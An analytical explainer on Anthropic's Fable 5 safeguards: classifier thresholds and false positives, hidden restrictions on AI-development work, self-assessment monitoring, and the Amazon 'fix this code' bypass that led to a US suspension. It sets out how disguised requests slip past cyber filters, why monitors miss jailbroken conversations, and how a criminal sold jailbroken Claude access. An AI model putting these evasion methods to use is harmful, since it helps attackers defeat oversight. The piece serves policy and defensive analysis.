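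Anthropic treats searching for software vulnerabilities as low-risk dual use if other widely available models or tools can find the same flaw, and as high-risk dual use if they can't. The boundary therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model. The rule is also hard for a filter to apply, because it may be unclear how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it.

The cyber classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating in games or the automated copying of websites. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these subjects and considers others harmless.

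### A wide margin and an older model

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models, so a cyber request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This also makes disguises less effective. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and a disguise lowers the score of a ransomware request from 0.9 to 0.4. The disguised request would pass a filter with a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.2 would block it. The attacker would then need a heavier disguise, which may also make the model's answer worse.

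When the filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model. At launch this was always Claude Opus 4.8, but by August Anthropic was sending blocked biology questions to the newer Opus 5. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive for users, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. An attacker may still get help from a capable model, subject to that model's own safeguards, but not any extra help Fable 5 could have given.

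The first biology filter covered nearly the whole subject, whereas Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it blocked more because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

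Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months.

### What the false alarms cost

At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the company's classifiers would have refused in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 exchanges and blocks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, about five times the rate in the trial. The true rate depends on session length and how often one session triggers several blocks.

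The burden also varied between users. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government*, an online article, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback in 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly on scientific questions. A biologist would have run into it on almost every work question. Professional network testers had a similar problem, but Anthropic intended those blocks, so they would not count as classifier mistakes.

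Some blocks affected work unrelated to either subject. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

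*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, defends the strict filters. Mowshowitz argues that the only realistic alternative was to have no Fable 5 at all, in which case people would have used the older Opus model for everything instead of in 5% of sessions. This is a good argument for most users, but it matters much less to a virologist, who would have got the older model for nearly all professional questions either way.

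### The August change in biology

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more permissive one. Its engineers rewrote the constitution, the written rules from which they generate training data, to describe harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

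The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means or how a disease causes its symptoms. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. If the first filter blocked nearly every biology question, the new one still blocked about one in seven. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had set off the filters throughout the adjustment period and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

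Anthropic published little evidence that the looser filter was still safe. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but did not say what share of harmful requests either version missed, or whether anyone had tried to jailbreak the new one. Filters that miss 1% and 5% of harmful requests would both generally trigger, but the second lets through five times as many. When Anthropic tested the retraining of an earlier biology classifier in 2025, it gave more informative results, reporting both the fall in successful attacks and the rise in blocked legitimate questions.

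Most of the newly allowed questions have little to do with weapons work, so answering them probably adds little danger. The larger risk is that an attacker could disguise a dangerous question as one of them. Making a question look medical didn't help much against the first filter, because it blocked ordinary medical questions too. Testers would have to attack the new version to find out how much protection it had lost.

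### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and a revised cyber filter. Anthropic said people using Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Elsewhere in the announcement, it described this as 60% fewer false positives.

The two descriptions are not equivalent, because Anthropic had also changed its policy. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, including obscure ones that Fable 5's filter was supposed to block searches for. Anthropic still restricts writing programs that exploit those vulnerabilities, testing networks by breaking into them, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, including 40 times on vulnerability searches that the new policy allows, and the new filter intervenes 40 times. Total interventions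 have fallen by 60%, but interventions on everything else have fallen only from 60 to 40, or by a third. Anthropic did not say how much of the actual reduction came from the new policy.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had widened the cyber safety margin again because the model was better at cyberattacks. It also said there were fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But the card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so its count may leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks deliberately as part of the margin. The filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

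Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, again has strong safeguards in both subjects. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser filters. This helps professional testers and virologists more directly than retraining a classifier would, because the company can check who they are.

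The system card for Fable 5.2 also indicates how much a missed biology request could matter. Anthropic asked teams to complete difficult scientific projects with Mythos 5.2 in 16 hours. In an excerpt quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. As a model improves, each request its filter misses can do more harm, even if the miss rate stays the same.

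### Restrictions that users could not see

When the cyber or biology filter blocks a request, the system shows the user a notice. At launch, Fable 5 also had restrictions that showed no notice. They applied to work on the most advanced language models, such as building their training infrastructure.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the system card's passage on these requests. Fable 5 answered them itself instead of passing them to another model, but Anthropic made its answers less effective by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic said that using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms, and that it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break them.

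Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% or more of their requests would have been affected. The actual proportion was probably lower, since organisations that develop AI tend to be heavy users.

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. The next day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restrictions visible, according to Goldman. On 11 June, Anthropic noted in the system card's list of changes that an earlier version had described the original restrictions.

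Anthropic explained its original decision in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible filter, so such a filter has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible filter can have a narrower target, which had let the company release one quickly with very few false positives. The company warned that making the restrictions visible would make them easier to get around, and that users would see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

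The first part of this argument is sound. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the latest disguise failed and can try another, as participants in Anthropic's public challenge did. If the filter triggers without notice, the attacker gets a poor answer and can't easily tell whether the filter or the model's own limits caused it. When attackers can keep adjusting their requests, the developer has to block more requests that resemble forbidden ones, and many of those will be harmless.

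However, an honest user can't identify the cause of a poor answer either. A programmer might spend days trying to fix weak code without suspecting a filter. Users also complain less about errors they can't see, so the developer loses one way of learning about false positives, and outsiders can't check the claim that there were very few. The secrecy was also incomplete. Anthropic had announced the restrictions in the system card, so an attacker could have looked for them by giving the same task to another model and comparing the answers.

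### Thirty days of records

A provider can keep its monitoring hidden without making the answers worse. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. It says it then deletes the data in almost all cases, logs every time an employee looks at it, and will not train new models on it.

These records let Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests, each of which might seem harmless. If a researcher reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can search the previous 30 days of traffic for anyone who has already used it. The records can also show where the filters are blocking harmless requests. But 30 days covers only part of a project that takes months, as OpenAI expects developing a biological weapon would.

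Business customers objected to the storage. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls, with any human review done by the customer's own staff by default. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, so Anthropic can't go back through their conversations when it learns of a new jailbreak.

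The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use disabled both Anthropic's biology filters and the logging of what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, it could later have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

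### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Thirty days of traffic is far too much for people to read, so Anthropic needs an automatic way to choose what they review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also gives the conversation a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence.

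The assessment needs only the short instruction and a few words of output, because Claude has just processed the conversation and the server still holds the results in memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the additional computing for the assessment at less than 2%. A separate monitor would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. The user does not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation.

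The method also works better with more capable models. According to the same article, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations in one test, while the largest caught 96% with the same false positive rate. Claude could also detect kinds of misuse that were missing from its training for this task. When the engineers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud.

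Self-assessment worked much less well when Anthropic used it to block attacks as they happened. The attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The article's explanation is that attackers who see a block can change their request and try again. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments afterwards. Every night, its system groups the flags by organisation and refers accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team.

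Anthropic had claimed the same advantage for its hidden restrictions, but the effect on users is different here. A legitimate researcher whom Claude wrongly flags still gets a full answer, and a reviewer can dismiss the flag. But an attacker also gets a full answer unless another filter blocks it.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects to self-assessment because a jailbreak that persuades Claude to help might also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less, but it isn't the model the attacker has just persuaded. O'Shei expects companies to use both. Anthropic uses both and describes self-assessment as an additional layer.

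The objection is reasonable, but the second task is easier in some respects. Claude can see its finished answer when it assesses the conversation, and a request that looked innocent may no longer look so beside the harmful instructions Claude gave in response. The live test results are consistent with both views, since the assessment caught some successful jailbreaks but missed more than half.

### Agreement between two monitors

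On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a language model given written instructions. These figures measure how often the two monitors agreed. They equal the share of all misuse caught only if the stronger classifier flags every harmful conversation and nothing else.

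Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier correctly flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. The reported figure would be 78% whether self-assessment flagged all of the other 200 or none of them, so the share of harmful conversations it catches could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

The lower end may be more realistic for well-disguised requests. Both monitors are language models reading the same text, so a disguise that works on one may work on the other. Claude's training could make this more likely. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and engineers rewarded it for giving similar priority scores. If Mythos Preview and the classifier in the test missed the same kinds of requests, the two monitors would agree partly because Claude had learned to miss them too.

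The comparison can also make self-assessment look worse than it is, because the test counts a false positive whenever Claude recognises misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that, in practice, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks requests, but it is more acceptable when reviewers use the flags only to choose what to look at first. They can start with the highest priority scores and with organisations that have many flags, although someone who misuses the model only once could remain far down the list.

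### Misuse in practice

凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 severe violations related to child abuse from a single business customer, and that Anthropic sent evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit organisation. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams in which criminals first win their victims' trust. These cases show that a company watching only for weapons and hacking would miss a great deal of harm. They are little evidence of how well the cyber and biology filters work, because those filters were built for other subjects.

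In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers, probably working for a state, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The model carried out most of the operation by itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, criminal groups and political activists now run similar campaigns. The attackers in the 2025 campaign probably did not have to get past a cyber filter like Fable 5's, since even the later Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests.

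*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case that occurred after Anthropic had introduced such filters. On 31 March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus models on an online forum. By 21 June, Trim was advertising a product that combined Claude Opus 4.8 with another company's model and 14 ordinary scanning tools to search websites for weaknesses. The security company Cato Networks found the posts.

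FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, the model that answers cyber requests blocked on Fable 5. Trim's product is consistent with that result, because a website scanner needs help with only a few kinds of task, and a partial bypass could be enough. Much of that help might not require a bypass at all, since checking a website for known flaws is also routine defensive work. Finding no universal jailbreak therefore can't show that a model is useless to criminals.

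Trim also had reasons to exaggerate, since the account of what the product could do comes from the seller's own advertisement. The advertisement claimed that part of the product was based on a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a leaked one would be worth little. Trim's guide recommended switching to other companies' models when Claude refused to help, which suggests that the jailbreaks were not fully reliable.

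Trim claimed to have paid a reseller $4 for the key used to reach Claude, which may be the most useful detail for a defender. If replacement keys are that cheap, closing an account does little to stop such a business unless Anthropic can recognise the same activity when it resumes under another customer's name.

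## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a partial bypass

Three days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to it, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cyber filter. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July 2026. Officials regarded the bypass as a threat to national security, while Anthropic said it only let users do what they could already do with weaker models. The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of the danger, but it is less clear that the filter worked as Anthropic intended.

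### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

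On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to talk Anthropic into withdrawing the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat. A source familiar with Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that the warning came without notice.

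The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release, but Anthropic could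 not bring Fable 5 back until the government agreed.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public account of Amazon's report. She founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion of Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

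The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities, along with new programs in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code's security, but it wrote repairs when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

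Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a repair can help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Suppose a shop's website passes whatever a visitor types straight to its customer database, and the repaired version checks the text first. Anyone who compares the two versions can see which line was weak and look for a shop that still runs the old one.

A test of the repair can be even more useful to an attacker. To check that the new version is safe, the programmer sends it the kind of text that would have broken the old one. The same test may work as an attack on an unrepaired website. The Amazon researchers' test scripts could therefore be ordinary quality control or the beginnings of an exploit, depending on who ran them and where.

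### Why the government intervened

Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do without its filters. A US official told the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in classified government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). On 11 June, the day Amazon raised its concerns, Senator Mark Warner had told a Senate committee that the tool broke into almost all such systems within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. If Warner was right, the public had access to a model with these abilities, and only its safeguards kept users from using them.

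Amazon also had good reasons to be careful about giving the warning, because it had invested billions in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing, and stood to lose money if the model was withdrawn. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS says that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Some of the callers may have been passing on a concern instead of reporting a bypass of their own.

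The government also objected to how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also argued in his post that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic had at first insisted that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

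Both descriptions could fit the same conversations. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and an official who wanted the model taken down could reasonably have heard that as a refusal. The 90-minute deadline also left little room for compromise. Judging by its 2025 test of filter repairs, Anthropic could not have retrained and deployed a classifier in that time, so it could have complied only by switching the models off.

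Officials had some reason to act before they knew how far the bypass reached. They could lift an order within weeks, as they did, but they could not undo a successful attack on a power grid. This argument is strongest for the first few days and weakens with time, because the government could have had the same requests tried on other models.

Some critics doubted that security was the real motive, since Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. The government's motive has no bearing on what the Amazon researchers found.

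### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find without a bypass.

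When the controls ended, Anthropic said it had tried the report's tasks on other models. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such bypasses. Administration officials partly answered this when they told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, a narrow bypass is tolerable on most models but not on one with Mythos's abilities. That argument holds only if the bypass gave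 access to those abilities, which the Amazon report did not show.

Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter saying the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories used other models for security work every day, so the letter is useful evidence about those models, but it is weak evidence about Amazon's report, which Moussouris acknowledges her colleagues had not read.

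Moussouris disputed that there had been a bypass at all. In her view, the requests worked because they were defensive. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day, and she called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, likewise called the alleged bypass "the system working as intended".

### Whether the filter failed

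The filter refused the Amazon researchers' first request, but they changed it and obtained much of what they had originally asked for. Xu and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak also requires the original request to be harmful, which helps explain the disagreement. Anyone who thinks a security review of some code is harmless will conclude that the filter should have allowed the request the first time.

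Anthropic's list of what the filter should block allows a more exact test of each thing Fable 5 did, although the company published the full list only after the model returned.

| What Fable 5 did | Where it belongs on Anthropic's list | Did the filter fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws that were simple or already identified | Benign | No |
| Found flaws that other public models can find | Low-risk dual use, which the filter allows in many cases and blocks in others | Only by being inconsistent |
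| Wrote code demonstrating an exploit | Probably exploit development, which is high-risk dual use | Probably, in one case |

Anthropic called the finding a borderline case because, according to the second row, the bypass reached only requests in the filter's safety margin, which are probably harmless. The filter still treated two requests for similar work differently because of their wording. That is a weakness, since attackers can choose their words, but here it exposed nothing that Anthropic considered dangerous.

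The third row fits Anthropic's account less well. Anthropic describes everything the technique produced as routine defensive work, but it also lists exploit development among the things Fable 5 should not do. It says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can build them from a published repair. If the demonstration was a working exploit, the filter failed at its stated task, even if Haiku 4.5 could easily have written the same code. The filter may have been right to let the code through if it was only a test of a repair. Outsiders would need to see the code to tell which it was.

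### Whether anyone gained a dangerous ability

A filter can fail without giving an attacker anything new if the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison with other models suggests that this was true of the Amazon finding. The open letter and Moussouris's account also suggest this, and none of the officials quoted in June named a vulnerability that only Fable 5 had found.

The design of Amazon's test limits this evidence. The researchers chose code whose flaws they already knew, which made it easy to check whether the model had found them. But a test with easy flaws can't show how well the technique would work on hard ones. Suppose a program contains ten flaws. Any good model can find eight of them, but only Mythos can find the other two. Researchers who know about only the first eight would see Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 perform equally well. An attacker who sent Fable 5 the same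 program with the same innocent request might also get the other two.

Anthropic wrote that the reported technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which describes what the researchers obtained. This would be more reassuring if Anthropic had also tried the technique on flaws that other models miss, but its account of the review does not mention such a test. A request to fix some code does not show how well hidden the flaws are, so a filter that reads only the request could not have distinguished easy cases from hard ones.

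The technique would probably also have been of limited use to an attacker. Mythos had alarmed officials because it could find several vulnerabilities, combine them and carry out an attack by itself. The Amazon researchers, by contrast, got Fable 5 to work on one piece of code at a time and did part of the work by hand. Kahn concludes that the bypass did not give access to the model's most powerful abilities. In interim tests before the release, the UK AI Security Institute had also found it much harder to get Fable 5 to carry out long tasks than to give single answers.

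### What the new classifier blocks

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reported the figure only for the technique that had prompted the controls.

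The figure covers only one known method, which Anthropic had already trained the classifier to recognise, so it does not estimate how many cyberattacks or jailbreaks the filter stops in general. Anthropic also did not publish how many prompts it used or how much they varied. Slightly different wordings of one request would be a much easier test than requests from many programmers with different kinds of code. Even with the known method, an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance of getting through than the rate for a single request suggests.

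The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. An attacker who repeated the researchers' requests after 1 July might therefore have got much the same help from the older model, unless its own safeguards blocked them. The new classifier mainly protects against attackers using Fable 5 to find harder flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, but it also prevents defenders from using Fable 5 to find them. Amazon had not tested these harder flaws.

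Ordinary users faced more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Programmers constantly ask for help fixing code, so even a small increase affects many people.

In June, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's classifier seems to contradict the first prediction, at least for the exact technique, but the company's own admission supports the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the organisations most in need of help will suffer most, because few of them will qualify for Mythos. She also expects other US developers to tighten their filters so that the government does not single them out.

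In September, less than three months after the order, Anthropic reversed part of the restriction by letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. The change allowed most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no common way to rate how serious the bypass was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

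An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
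- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the sum determines the level unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

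Anthropic illustrates the exception with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a vast number of Java programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at different dates. It assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain at that date is large. Every security scanner detects the flaw today, so the gain is now zero. The next table shows invented scores for this example.

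| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | not scored |
| Discoverability | 1 | not scored |
| Result | a sum of 7 | CJS-0 |

The model behaves identically in both columns. Without the exception, the jailbreak would still score 3 today because it is fairly easy to use and obtain, even though it would give an attacker nothing.

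The example also shows a weakness of adding scores. In 2021, a jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would have scored nothing for breadth, although that one flaw put a large part of the internet at risk. For such cases, Anthropic's draft lets the assessor raise the calculated level, but never lower it. Reasons for raising it include a new critical flaw in widely used software, or a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix or becomes worse in combination with others. The draft does not make clear whether an assessor can also raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero.

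Anthropic's evidence would put the Amazon finding at CJS-0. It would have scored much higher on the other three axes, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities, needed no skill with language models, and by 15 June was described in the news for anyone to read. An official who looked mainly at how simple and public the bypass was could easily have thought it serious. Most of the disagreement in June was about capability gain, so it makes sense for the scale to start there.

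The score depends on which other models the assessor tries and on which tasks, and in June the assessor was the company whose product was offline. The assessor must also decide whether a rival's model counts as an available tool if it helps only after a jailbreak. FAR.AI's comparison suggests that such a jailbreak can be easy to find. If the model does count, one developer's weak safeguards would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on everyone else's models.

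### The axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS had suggested its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but divide the problem differently.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests the method works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across subjects |
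| How long a task the method can sustain | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work it takes to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily others can get the method | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful addition in CNAS's scheme. A jailbreak that gets single answers and one that keeps an AI agent working through a whole attack could be equally broad, but the second would do far more of an attacker's work. Anthropic's assessors can reflect this difference only indirectly, by giving the second a higher score for capability gain or ease of weaponization. CNAS rates depth on its own axis, which suits Fable 5 well because the model's safeguards were much weaker on single questions than on long tasks.

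CNAS does not combine its axes into a single score or set a level at which the government should act. This avoids giving very different jailbreaks the same score, but makes the government's decision harder to predict. Two officials could agree that a jailbreak was narrow, shallow and widely known, and still disagree about what to do. CNAS lists possible responses, from repairing the bypass or checking users' identities to closing public access, but says only that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response.

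The larger difference is who assesses the jailbreak. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would score jailbreaks on a shared scale and tell the government about significant ones. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on other companies' models and coordinate the response. Such a check might have been quick in June, since Anthropic had compared the report's results with GPT-5.5's capabilities by the evening of the order. If a government team had made the same comparison that morning, officials would not have had to choose whether to trust Amazon or Anthropic.

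### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Much of the evidence in the dispute came from unnamed sources or from companies describing their own tests. Nolan notes that the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not find out why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned the suspicion in their talks about the bypass. If the suspicion were correct, it would show that somebody wanted to use the technique, but not that the technique had given the group anything new. Anthropic's stored traffic might not settle the question, because a spy's request to fix some code looks much like any other programmer's.

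Some claims in Anthropic's favour are just as hard to check. The company says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Such support from an independent body would be significant, but the statement doesn't give the number of hours spent, attack methods tried or failures found. The description is also compatible with the weakness Amazon found.

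Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, made public claims in June and July that raise the same difficulty. Even a screenshot of a dangerous-looking answer would not prove a bypass of Fable 5. It might leave out the notice that the system had passed the request to Opus 4.8, so the answer could be the older model's. It also would not show how many attempts had failed first, whether the instructions would work, or whether another model would have given them freely. Anthropic does not count some so-called jailbreaks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, as failures.

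Publishing the full method of a jailbreak would let others check it, but would also give it to attackers. Jailbreakers therefore have a good reason to keep details private, and a lack of public proof does not make a claim false. However, someone without a working method could use the same reason as an excuse. An independent tester could reproduce the method in private and publish only the result, including which model answered and the share of attempts that worked.

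When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Later complaints about unanswered reports are difficult to judge, because without a reply neither the sender nor the public can tell why a report went unanswered. The company may have ignored a serious report, or the report may have been a duplicate, been impossible to reproduce or given an attacker nothing new.

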